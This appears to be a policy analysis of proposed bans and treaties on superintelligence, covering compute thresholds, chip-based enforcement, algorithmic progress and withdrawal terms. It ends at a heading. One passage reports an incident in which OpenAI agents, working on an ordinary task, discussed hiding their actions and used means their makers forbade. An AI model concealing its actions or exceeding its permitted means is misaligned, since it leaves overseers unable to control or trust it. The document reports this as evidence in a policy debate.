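In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the sponsors justify the pause partly by citing AI companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their models became too dangerous, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The bill would take that decision away from the companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the bill's penalty for companies, which the sponsors call the "corporate death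 penalty", means forcing them to dissolve and permanently cease business.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The same report considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority. The bill did not yet have a number when Roll Call covered its release on 23 September. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if the party won both chambers in the November midterms.

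### ControlAI's American draft

ControlAI has also shared its own draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. Miotti describes it as a ban on developing superintelligence that would let other AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness. It is narrower than the Sanders and Casar bill, which would temporarily pause all advanced AI, and perhaps easier for Republicans to support. Definitions can greatly affect what a ban covers, as the British bill shows. Miotti's description includes no definition, compute threshold or penalties, so it is hard to tell how much AI the ban would stop.

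His plan for other countries has changed more. In 2023 he wanted an international agency and a single laboratory exempt from the cap, and *A Narrow Path* still relied on international institutions. Now he wants agreements between pairs of countries, backed by deterrence and by Western control of the chip supply. He writes that this "does not mean a global regulator". Countries that joined would ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it.

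This is easier to win support for in Washington, but it omits much of what the treaty drafts tried to settle. The two bills legislators introduced leave the same matters to later talks. Neither lets foreign inspectors into data centres, requires owners to move their AI chips to places that other governments can monitor, or adopts the 10^24 cap that Miotti and MIRI both chose. The British bill does list verification and inspection among the aims of the negotiations, so ministers would at least have to seek them.

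The bills also leave out air strikes, which is sensible for a first law. A ban on a country's own companies doesn't need a clause about bombing another country's, and few legislators would vote for one. But the question of whether to use force returns as soon as a country outside the agreement decides to build superintelligence.

### Whether superintelligence is a real threat

In July 2026, Persuasion published a reply to Miotti's essay by a writer with decades of experience in computing. The writer accepts that AI can be dangerous and wants independent experts to test and approve at least the more powerful systems, but rejects the ban, disputing the reasoning behind it.

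The critic first disputes the idea that AI could exceed human intelligence, arguing that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, and covers many abilities that nobody can add up into one score. An AI that passes the bar exam is still not a competent lawyer. This is a good objection to the American definition, which requires someone to decide when AI exceeds people across most domains. It is a weak objection to the British one, because a system that could shut down the army's communications would be dangerous whatever its IQ.

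The critic also doubts that AI can improve itself without limit. Programs have long translated and optimised other programs, and the critic sees chatbots as the latest in a long series of easier programming languages. Most processes also eventually stop improving. But a compiler carries out what a programmer has already decided, while the worry is about an AI that decides what to try next. The British bill draws its line at roughly this distinction. Improvement could also stop far above human ability, as it could in chess, so a ceiling is reassuring only if we know it is low.

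The critic calls it preposterous that AI would conclude that humanity is a nuisance to exterminate. The argument from Miotti's side doesn't depend on AI reaching that conclusion. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to complete an assignment and discussed hiding what they did. Nobody had given them a hostile goal. The incident came nowhere near causing extinction, but it is evidence that a system can pursue an ordinary task by means its makers forbade.

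The critic finds chatbots more transparent than older software because users can read their reasoning. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models. That figure can only be a rough guess, but the reasoning a chatbot displays is text the model wrote, and it may leave out what led to the answer.

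The strongest part of the reply is that a ban could block tools people need to survive. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and advanced AI might help with asteroids, climate change or a collapse of the food supply. Miotti answers that he wants to ban only superintelligence and that other AI is vital for science and defence. Casar expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs and points out that his bill would not pause all AI.

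That answer works for the ban itself, but less well for the rules around it. The American pause covers every system above the threshold, including one trained for medicine. The British precautions extend to abilities that might transfer to a precursor skill, and knowledge of how viruses spread is useful for both weapons and vaccines. Negotiators could limit the harm to medical research with exemptions like MIRI's. Even then, people would die if a vaccine arrived ten years late, perhaps very many, but humanity would have no chance to try again after building a superintelligence that nobody could control.

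### Trump, China and the race

President Trump objects for a different reason. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. He said the United States was winning a race against China and that whoever won superintelligence would win altogether. Casar said some people in the technology industry also opposed a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

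Miotti replies that superintelligence threatens every country wherever it is built, so an American ban must come with a policy to prevent it elsewhere. Whether this answers Trump depends on whether the winner of the race could control the superintelligence it built. If it could, finishing first would bring enormous power, and a unilateral ban would be a serious sacrifice. Otherwise, the winner would lose along with everyone else. Someone unsure whether the winner could keep control should prefer a treaty to a domestic ban, because a treaty also removes the risk of losing the race.

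Miotti's plan is strongest if governments act soon, as he urges, while China still needs Western chip technology. He is less convincing when he dismisses the proposal by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to "pace" development, writing that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. A slowdown would at least give governments more time to negotiate the ban he wants, though they might waste it.

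Trump's order to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" has also made the terms more confusing, because in government documents a ban on superintelligence could now look like a ban on AI.

### What governments agreed to instead

Countries and company heads at the UN also called for control of AI that week, but they agreed no halt. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre responded by demanding measures that each country could take alone, including licences, liability for companies and a halt to AI that improves itself. He did not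 ask for the global compute limits he had proposed in 2025.

After President Xi's visit to Washington, the American government announced a narrower agreement with China on 25 September. It included a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese government's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Given Trump's order, the American name doesn't show that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

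The announced measures include no limit on training and no inspections. The incident channel most resembles the hotline in Miotti's 2023 treaty and the secure communication channels in the second of MIRI's six stages, though MIRI would add advance notice of training runs. The channel is worth having because it could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Two days before the announcement, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The dialogue gives the two governments a place to discuss such an agreement.

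## The compute limits compared, and whether they would still work

The American bill and the treaty drafts set their limits far apart, and better training methods make any fixed limit less effective every year. Of two blueprints from 2025, one sets the highest cap of all, and the other explains how to enforce a cap without choosing a number.

### Two blueprints from 2025

Aguirre proposes that governments forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including training. They would also forbid any AI system that runs faster than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. Developers would have to report the computation behind any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations a second. They would start with quarterly estimates and eventually attach cryptographic proof of the total to every output.

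*Keep the Future Human* counts all the computation in the "causal graph" of an output, including the training of every neural network that contributed to it. If a company used a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the large model's computation would presumably count too. MIRI's draft counts each run separately, and ControlAI's licences might miss a model merged from several small ones, so this rule is better on both points. But it would be hard to apply to models trained on the open internet, because nobody can trace which chatbots wrote which pages.

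Aguirre would enforce the caps mostly through the chips. Each chip would sign messages with a secret key, which would let a regulator check its location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a message within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Chips could also be made to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop after a set amount of work until a regulator renewed their licence. Aguirre thinks today's chips already have the hardware for a first version and that only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate. That may be enough to control companies that mostly obey the law, but Scher and colleagues expect that controls able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop.

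He doesn't expect compute caps to stop AGI. He writes that unless a cap is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would therefore make developers strictly liable (responsible for any harm even if they were careful) for AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties or is safe enough. He expects the fear of lawsuits to stop most companies well before they reach his caps, which serve as a backstop against superintelligence.

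Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, design a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a threshold. One of them works at PauseAI. They mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 operations a second as figures that others have proposed, but set none themselves. Most of their methods come from earlier work at MIRI, and they estimate how long each would take to develop:

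- Offline licences would give each chip a budget of operations, after which it would stop or slow down sharply. Manufacturers could add them to existing chips through a software update within a year, but a well-funded opponent could probably tamper with them.
- Limits on connections between chips would also take less than a year, though newer training methods may get around them.
- Sealed modules would put a small supervising processor in a tamper-proof box with each chip. The processor would pass on a "receipt" for the operations behind each result, so that inspectors could add up the total for a finished model. These need several years of research.

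An H100 running at full speed would use up a budget of 10^21 operations in about twelve days. A regulator could then refuse to renew the licence, for instance because someone had moved the chip to a forbidden country. But the budget would cover inference as well as training, so the regulator would still need to find out what the chip had been doing. A developer could also split a forbidden run into smaller ones that each stayed within the limit, which Al Ramiah and colleagues admit may be hard to detect.

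They would also limit how many AI chips companies make. American drug regulators already set yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on expected legitimate use, and governments could do the same for chips. This would slow the growth of computing power but would not affect chips already sold.

### The thresholds side by side

| Proposal | Figure | What it triggers | Who can change it |
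|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP; 10^24 FLOP | Safeguards; a ban | A planned agency, with yearly reviews by the parties |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP; 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Only a joint laboratory may continue; a ban for everyone | Open to periodic revision |
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second | A training licence; a licence for the data centre | An AI Safety Board in each country |
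| Scholefield and colleagues | None yet | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | The national safety institutes |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second; 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second | Reporting; a ban | The governments that impose it |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None yet | A pause | Regulators, advised by an expert panel |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training; 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring; a ban; a ban | The Director-General for 30 days, then the Executive Council |
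| Sanders and Casar | 10^25 FLOP | A temporary pause | Congress, unless it delegates the power |

The outright bans start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, partly because the proposals are meant to prevent different things. MIRI wants no new model to outperform the existing ones, so its cap has to be below the compute used to train frontier models. Aguirre relies on liability for everything short of superintelligence, so his cap can be above the compute used to train any model that existed when he wrote.

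The last column matters as much as the figures, because each limit will need lowering. Scholefield and colleagues cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's advice to review thresholds as often as every couple of months. Miotti and Wasil's yearly conference in Geneva would meet too rarely for that. The European Commission can update the European Union's threshold faster, without a full vote in Parliament. MIRI's proposed Director-General could change the limit the same day, but the change would lapse if either the United States or China objected. In a crisis, a national board like ControlAI's would probably be the quickest to make a lasting change, but it would apply to only one country.

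### Where real models fall

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. The estimate is fairly reliable because DeepSeek published the details. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb that gave Llama 2's total (parameters times tokens times six) gives 3.3 × 10^24 when only the parameters in use are counted. Counting all 671 billion would make the result 18 times too high, which is a good reason not to use a model's size as the threshold.

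The figures for other leading models are less certain. Outside estimates are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly four months on 100,000 H100s doing useful work half the time.

MIRI's cap would have forbidden GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4. ControlAI's training licence would have applied to GPT-4 and Grok 4 but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 on many common tests when it came out. Aguirre's cap would have allowed all three, but Grok 4 had already used half of the allowance four months after he published his essay. One more doubling would have reached the cap, so a limit that looked generous in March 2025 would soon have affected the largest companies.

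### How quickly better methods undo the limits

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, based on models trained between 2012 and 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text, a skill that comes from pre-training, so their estimate leaves out improvements in post-training, such as teaching models to reason through a problem before answering.

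In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the rate at about six times a year. It compared models by their scores on ability tests, which post-training can raise greatly. Aguirre cites an older study of image recognition that found a rate of 2.5 times a year, close to Ho and colleagues' figure.

MIRI's estimate, from the same month as Epoch AI's, was between 16 and 60 times a year. Using models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI measured how quickly the smallest amount of computation used to reach each level of ability fell. The range comes from different ways of combining the results for different levels. This method tends to give higher figures because it follows only the most efficient developers. Small models can also learn from text written by larger ones, and their training totals don't include the computation that went into the larger models. MIRI presented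 the result as a quick analysis that could contain serious mistakes.

The time until a run at the cap matches a larger one depends heavily on which estimate of yearly improvement is right. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two runs' computation divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. GPT-4 used about 20 times as much computation as a 10^24 run, so with a threefold yearly improvement, a 10^24 run would match it after log 20 / log 3, or about 2.7 years.

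| Training run to match | At 3 times a year | At 6 times | At 16 times | At 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) | 1 year | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 13 months | 9 months |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |

These times start from the methods used for the original model, so for older models much of the time has already passed. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Even if methods have improved only threefold a year since then, a 10^24 FLOP run in October 2026 would match a run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP using the methods of early 2023, or two and a half times the compute used for GPT-4. Miotti's cap, meant to stop development near the level of ChatGPT, would now allow something considerably better.

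DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough check on the slowest estimate. It came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a seventh of the computation. If it had only equalled GPT-4, the computation needed to reach that level would have fallen about threefold a year. It was better on many tests, so the rate for a developer as good as DeepSeek was probably higher, though comparing one pair of models isn't enough to tell how much higher.

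The cap in MIRI's draft agreement allows for one or two years of algorithmic progress before it takes effect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then be equivalent to at most 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods. At MIRI's own estimate of 16 times a year, it would be equivalent to between 1.6 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the range of the leading models the cap was supposed to stay below.

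A ban on new large models might slow this down. MIRI's fast rates measure how quickly small models catch up with large ones, partly by learning from them. If nobody trains a better large model, small models can catch up with the best existing one but will then have no better model to learn from. After that, they could improve only through new methods, which is much harder. The 60-fold rate is therefore a reasonable warning of how soon 10^24 FLOP might be enough to match today's best models, but a poor forecast of how soon it might be enough to train a superintelligence.

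The rules on chips also depend on these rates. To keep the best permitted model at the same ability, the parties would have to lower the cap as methods improved. Methods would improve a hundredfold in 4.2 years at three times a year, 2.6 years at six times and 20 months at 16 times. The cap would then have to be 10^22 FLOP, which an owner of 16 unregistered H100s can reach in one or two weeks without an inspector. Scher and colleagues say the chip limit might have to drop to eight H100s, but this would only double the time needed for a forbidden run.

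MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent this. If it slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the 4.2 years would become more than 11. The ban could therefore be useful without working perfectly, but it would have to slow secret research as well as published research. Miotti and Wasil's treaty and ControlAI's plan leave human researchers free to look for better methods, so both would have to rely on officials to keep lowering the compute limits.

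### Running models instead of training them

Most of the thresholds concern training, so they rest on the assumption that halting training also halts progress. Scher and colleagues' judgement of existing models in August 2025 supported that assumption. But they warned that it would fail once an AI could automate much of AI development, because such an AI could make up for the hardware limits by finding more efficient algorithms.

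The companies' own reports from 2026 suggest that this has started. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

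There are good reasons to discount these figures. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude was leading. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

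A halt is probably most vulnerable to the kind of work the agents did well. Much algorithmic progress comes from trying many small changes and keeping those that help, which takes more engineering than originality. Many of these experiments stay under 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's draft requires no approval. Doubts about AI agents as researchers are therefore more reassuring about sudden breakthroughs than about steady improvements in efficiency. MIRI's August 2025 judgement needs repeating with 2026 models, since the draft would let people keep using them.

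Of these writers, only Aguirre caps inference, but the cap is too high to stop a company from running far more copies of a model than it has researchers. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If it uses 200 billion parameters per token and its chips do useful work a tenth of the time, a system running at the cap of 10^20 operations a second could write 25 million tokens a second. That is enough for 500,000 copies of the model writing 50 tokens a second each. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have only about 5,000 researchers. On the same assumptions, even the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored could run about 80 copies continuously.

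A much lower cap would also require a regulator to tell whether copies of an AI were cooperating. A company that serves millions of customers runs many copies at once, but they work separately, so they would not count as one system. The regulator could perhaps monitor the messages between copies, which is possible in a data centre with inspectors but nearly impossible in an office with two servers.

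Al Ramiah and colleagues describe another method, model locking, in which chips would encrypt a model's parameters during training so that only approved chips could run it. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. Locking would help keep a powerful model from spreading, but the developer could still use it internally for AI research. It would also come too late for any model that people can already download. Governments could require secure storage and limits on internal use from the first day of a halt for the strongest models that companies still keep to themselves.

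### Whether computation is the right thing to count

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds for much the same reasons as the treaty drafters do, because computation is easy to measure and tends to rise with capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) adds that more capable models are likely to have unexpected dangerous abilities not seen in existing ones. This supports paying more attention to the largest training runs even when nobody can name the danger in advance.

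Al Ramiah and colleagues considered other measures of hardware, such as how fast chips read memory or exchange data. Either can limit a training run more than the number of operations does, but both vary too much between systems to serve as a clear trigger.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues against compute limits on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which level of compute. DeepSeek-V3 is evidence for her view, since it outperformed GPT-4 with much less training compute.

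Her objection is strongest against thresholds that decide which models to examine, because a dangerous model below the threshold may escape attention altogether. It applies less to a cap set well below the frontier, which does not require anyone to know where danger begins. But such a cap also forbids many harmless models, a much greater burden than a few unnecessary tests. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds does not justify that burden, because they recommend them as an "initial filter" before closer scrutiny. Supporters of a cap must argue separately that the danger is serious enough to justify it, as MIRI does.

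Researchers also disagree about which computation to count. Some would include only pre-training, while others would add post-training and even inference. This mattered less when pre-training used nearly all the computation. Developers now use much more to post-train reasoning models, so a rule that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of what makes them capable. Aguirre would count all the computation that contributed to an output, which gives the most complete total but also the hardest one for an inspector to check.

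Even a perfect count would lose its value over time. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, support controls on computing power but expect progress in hardware and software to make many of them less effective. They also want the controls to apply only to specialised AI chips, and accept that people will increasingly be able to achieve risky capabilities on "ungovernable" computers outside the rules. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the current dependence on a narrow supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but that leverage lasts only as long as dangerous training needs specialised chips.

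Training models across scattered sites could weaken limits on the connections between chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that trained large models with about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips and got comparable results. They conclude that limits on connections should be used only alongside rules that track total computation. The same weakness affects MIRI's draft, which would let the technical body slow the connections between chips.

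Regulators also need a way to set each new cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using a broad set of ability tests. If a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP scored as well as earlier models trained with 10^24, the cap would fall from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This is more principled than asking experts to guess, but regulators would learn about a better training method only after someone had used it on a model they could test. A company or government that kept its method secret could keep training under the old, higher cap.

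The automatic yearly reduction that would suit ControlAI's licences would help here too, and the tests could speed it up. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell sixfold each year would be about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. If progress turned out to be slower than that, the cap would prevent some useful models from being trained, but if progress were faster, the cap could allow the superintelligence that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

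## When each halt starts, how long it lasts and how a state can leave

A fixed compute limit gets weaker every year as methods improve, so the timing of a halt matters as much as how strict it is. Three of the main proposals would start the halt right away. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would forbid systems above its cap as soon as it took effect, *A Narrow Path* calls on countries to pass its bans immediately, and Scher and colleagues would apply their training limits at once. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would begin without a halt, and Scholefield and colleagues would pause a model only if it failed the safety institutes' audits.

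### Stopping now or stopping on evidence

The case for stopping now is that evidence of danger may come too late. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so testers can find one only in a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues also worry that governments may start building large secret facilities once they see what superintelligence would mean for their power, though they think such facilities probably don't exist yet. In the summary of an earlier report, MIRI adds that a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that persuades governments to act, might never come.

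Fast training makes the problem worse. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, about five times the size of GPT-4's, in 12 days if it used 8-bit arithmetic and its chips did useful work half the time. The randomised trial that Righetti suggests to assess weapons risks would probably take months.

Supporters of a conditional treaty better explain why a government would sign. As with the automatic rules that Bengio and colleagues proposed, a government that expects slow progress gives up little by agreeing, while one that thinks the danger is two years away gets the halt it wants. Both can sign the same text without settling which of them is right.

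Past arms treaties are imperfect precedents for an immediate halt because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas every government negotiating those treaties knew what a battleship or a warhead could do. Scher and colleagues cite treaties that set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

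Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the risk. In practice, their immediate halt would also have to wait for evidence that convinced both governments. The disagreement is about whether states should write the terms before or after that point, and whether auditors or political leaders should decide when it has been reached.

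Writing the terms early is easy, but they will be hard to keep when a pause is due, because the country that has to pause will often be the one whose company is ahead and which has the most to lose by pausing. A treaty could combine the two approaches by setting a date on which a compute cap takes effect unless all the institutes agree that it can wait. Governments that expect slow progress could still get a delay, but they would have to justify it each time.

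MIRI has described a two-step halt, in which a short pause gives governments time to set up a stable, long-term moratorium. The short pause could be international, which MIRI thinks is probably safer and politically easier. The United States could also pause alone if it were confident that other countries' technology didn't yet pose a threat and used its own pause as leverage for a global one.

### How long the halt would last

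*A Narrow Path* aims for a halt of at least 20 years, to leave time to build international institutions and then develop a science of intelligence. Its summary presents the 20 years as how long the measures should hold, not as an expiry date. Nobody can estimate how long the science would take, so the figure makes more sense as a minimum for the political work than as a forecast for the research.

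Scher and colleagues' agreement "shall be of unlimited duration" because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. They say a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They also want time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentration of power, which could take years even if someone solved alignment quickly.

The main advantage of an open-ended halt is that it continues unless governments agree to lift it, while a fixed-term halt ends unless they agree to extend it. Anyone who fears extinction more than delay should prefer an open-ended halt.

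The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds it odd that the draft treaty accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book has unlimited duration, since they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. The two positions are compatible, because an unlimited treaty is only one without an expiry date. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was also unlimited, and the United States left it in 2019. Still, a government that hopes to build superintelligence one day might want the treaty to include explicit terms for ending the halt.

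Some people who share MIRI's fears think a very long halt is a mistake. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan published in July by six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. They would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, to give society more time to prepare.

One argument for this approach is that agreements fail, and a longer halt gives them more chances to do so. Advocates of slower development ran war games of such a regime and found that it often broke down. An agreement with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 46% chance of collapsing within 20 years. The other argument is that, besides time, safety researchers need money, computing power and capable models to experiment on, and a strict halt makes some of these harder to get.

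The draft by Scher and colleagues partly answers the second argument, because its technical body can approve supervised training runs above the cap for safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe. But critics want researchers to work with models as capable as people can confidently control, which would mean continuing to build more capable models. MIRI's supporters think an AI able to do the hardest safety research would already be too dangerous to trust. Neither side has much evidence, because nobody has built such a system.

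Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem for a halt of decades. At a threefold improvement each year, developers would need about 3.5 billion times less computation after 20 years. A single H100 could then do the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP run in under a second. Such a trend is unlikely to last that long, but even if a research ban cut the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, one H100 doing useful work half the time would need only about three and a half days by then. A compute cap can work by itself for a few years, but a 20-year halt would require governments to stop nearly all algorithmic progress.

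### What would end it

Miotti and Wasil's treaty lets its planned agency lift the compute cap if there is "compelling evidence" of safety. The same agency would do the research, so it would be judging its own readiness. Article II separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence, and the treaty has no clause for ending that ban. Even with the cap lifted, the agency would therefore break the treaty if it trained a system that reached human level.

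Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, but they put these in their paper and not in the treaty articles. The conditions include a strong field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders could add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and international stability.

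These are sensible conditions, but they don't bind anyone. Under the draft, the United States and China could agree to lift every limit at any time, even if none of the conditions were met. Either could also keep the halt in place for its own reasons after scientists had met them all. The articles don't distinguish safe from unsafe superintelligence, since Article I forbids developing it "by any means". In its summary, MIRI makes the narrower prediction that superhuman AI built with "present methods" would cause catastrophe. Governments would have to amend Article I before anyone could build a superintelligence, even one that everybody considered safe.

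The requirement for a track record is the hardest to satisfy in a meaningful way. During the halt, researchers could build up a record only on systems much weaker than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher problems to appear only at levels of ability where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Ten years of success with weaker systems would be encouraging, but it might not reveal much about those problems. Under the draft, two governments would eventually have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

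Negotiators could instead fix a term and, on the first day, create an independent body solely to write the conditions before the term ran out. This would give scientists a deadline and put the conditions in writing before anyone knew which country they would favour. The treaty would need to keep the halt in force if the body missed its deadline, because otherwise countries could end the halt by delaying the body's work.

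The conditional treaty's pause is simpler in principle because it covers one model, but the treaty sets no test for ending the pause, so a developer would not know what it had to fix.

### Taking effect, review and amendment

Miotti and Wasil's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it. Any two states, such as Luxembourg and Fiji, could bring it into force, and it would then bind only them. If the United States were one of the two and China were not, the cap would apply to American companies but not Chinese ones, so the big AI powers would probably wait for each other. The NPT avoided this by requiring ratification by three nuclear powers and forty other states. But a demanding rule can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which 44 listed states must all ratify, has never entered into force.

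The draft by Scher and colleagues has no clause on how it takes effect, although several of its rules depend on the date it does. The 120-day period for gathering chips starts on that date, and models created before it are exempt from the main training cap and face a limit only on further training. Developers would have a strong incentive to train their largest models between signature and entry into force. That gap was 20 months for the NPT, long enough for 100,000 H100s to complete about ten runs the size of Grok 4's. International law bars states from defeating the purpose of a treaty they have signed, but this rule is too vague to stop a training run. A standstill clause that capped training from the day of signature would remove this incentive.

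After that, the Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years and invite all the parties. Scher and colleagues chose three years instead of the NPT's five because AI changes quickly, and they think the interval may need to be even shorter. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be 27 times as efficient by the next conference. The technical body can propose changes to the limits at any time, so the interval matters less than it would under Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which would rely on its conferences to change the thresholds until it had an agency.

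The draft gives ordinary parties no vote on amendments. But a public report at each conference on progress towards the conditions for lifting the halt would at least show them whether the Council was keeping it in place for the stated reasons.

### The right to leave

The treaty texts copy the NPT's withdrawal formula almost word for word, so the state that wants to leave alone decides whether "extraordinary events" justify its withdrawal. The texts differ on how long the state must wait and what it must do before leaving.

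| Text | Notice | Who receives it | Must the state give reasons? | Duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Every other party and the UN Security Council | Yes | None |
| Miotti and Wasil | 6 months | The UN Secretary-General | Yes | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | The technical body | No | Surrender or disable its AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

A year's notice is long for an arms control treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days, though the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year. Article XV of the September 2025 version of MIRI's treaty (*If Anyone Builds It*) has the same notice period and similar duties, except that a central agency receives the notice. Scher and colleagues dropped the duty to give reasons, which looks like an oversight. Giving reasons would not burden the leaving state, and other governments could try to answer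 its complaint during the year.

During the 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it won't be able to develop or deploy dangerous AI afterwards. It must move its covered clusters and equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Once it has left, other parties can still take protective actions against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they found little in past treaties that goes this far.

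*A Narrow Path* and the conditional treaty are plans without treaty articles, so negotiators would have to draft the terms of leaving. Those terms matter particularly for the conditional treaty, because a government can see a pause coming. If it had to give only three months' notice, it could announce its withdrawal when its leading company's models started to look dangerous, and be out of the treaty before the institutes had finished their audits. To prevent this, the notice period would have to be longer than the likely gap between the first worrying test and the order to pause. If the British and American bills became law, a later Parliament or Congress could repeal them.

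### How North Korea left

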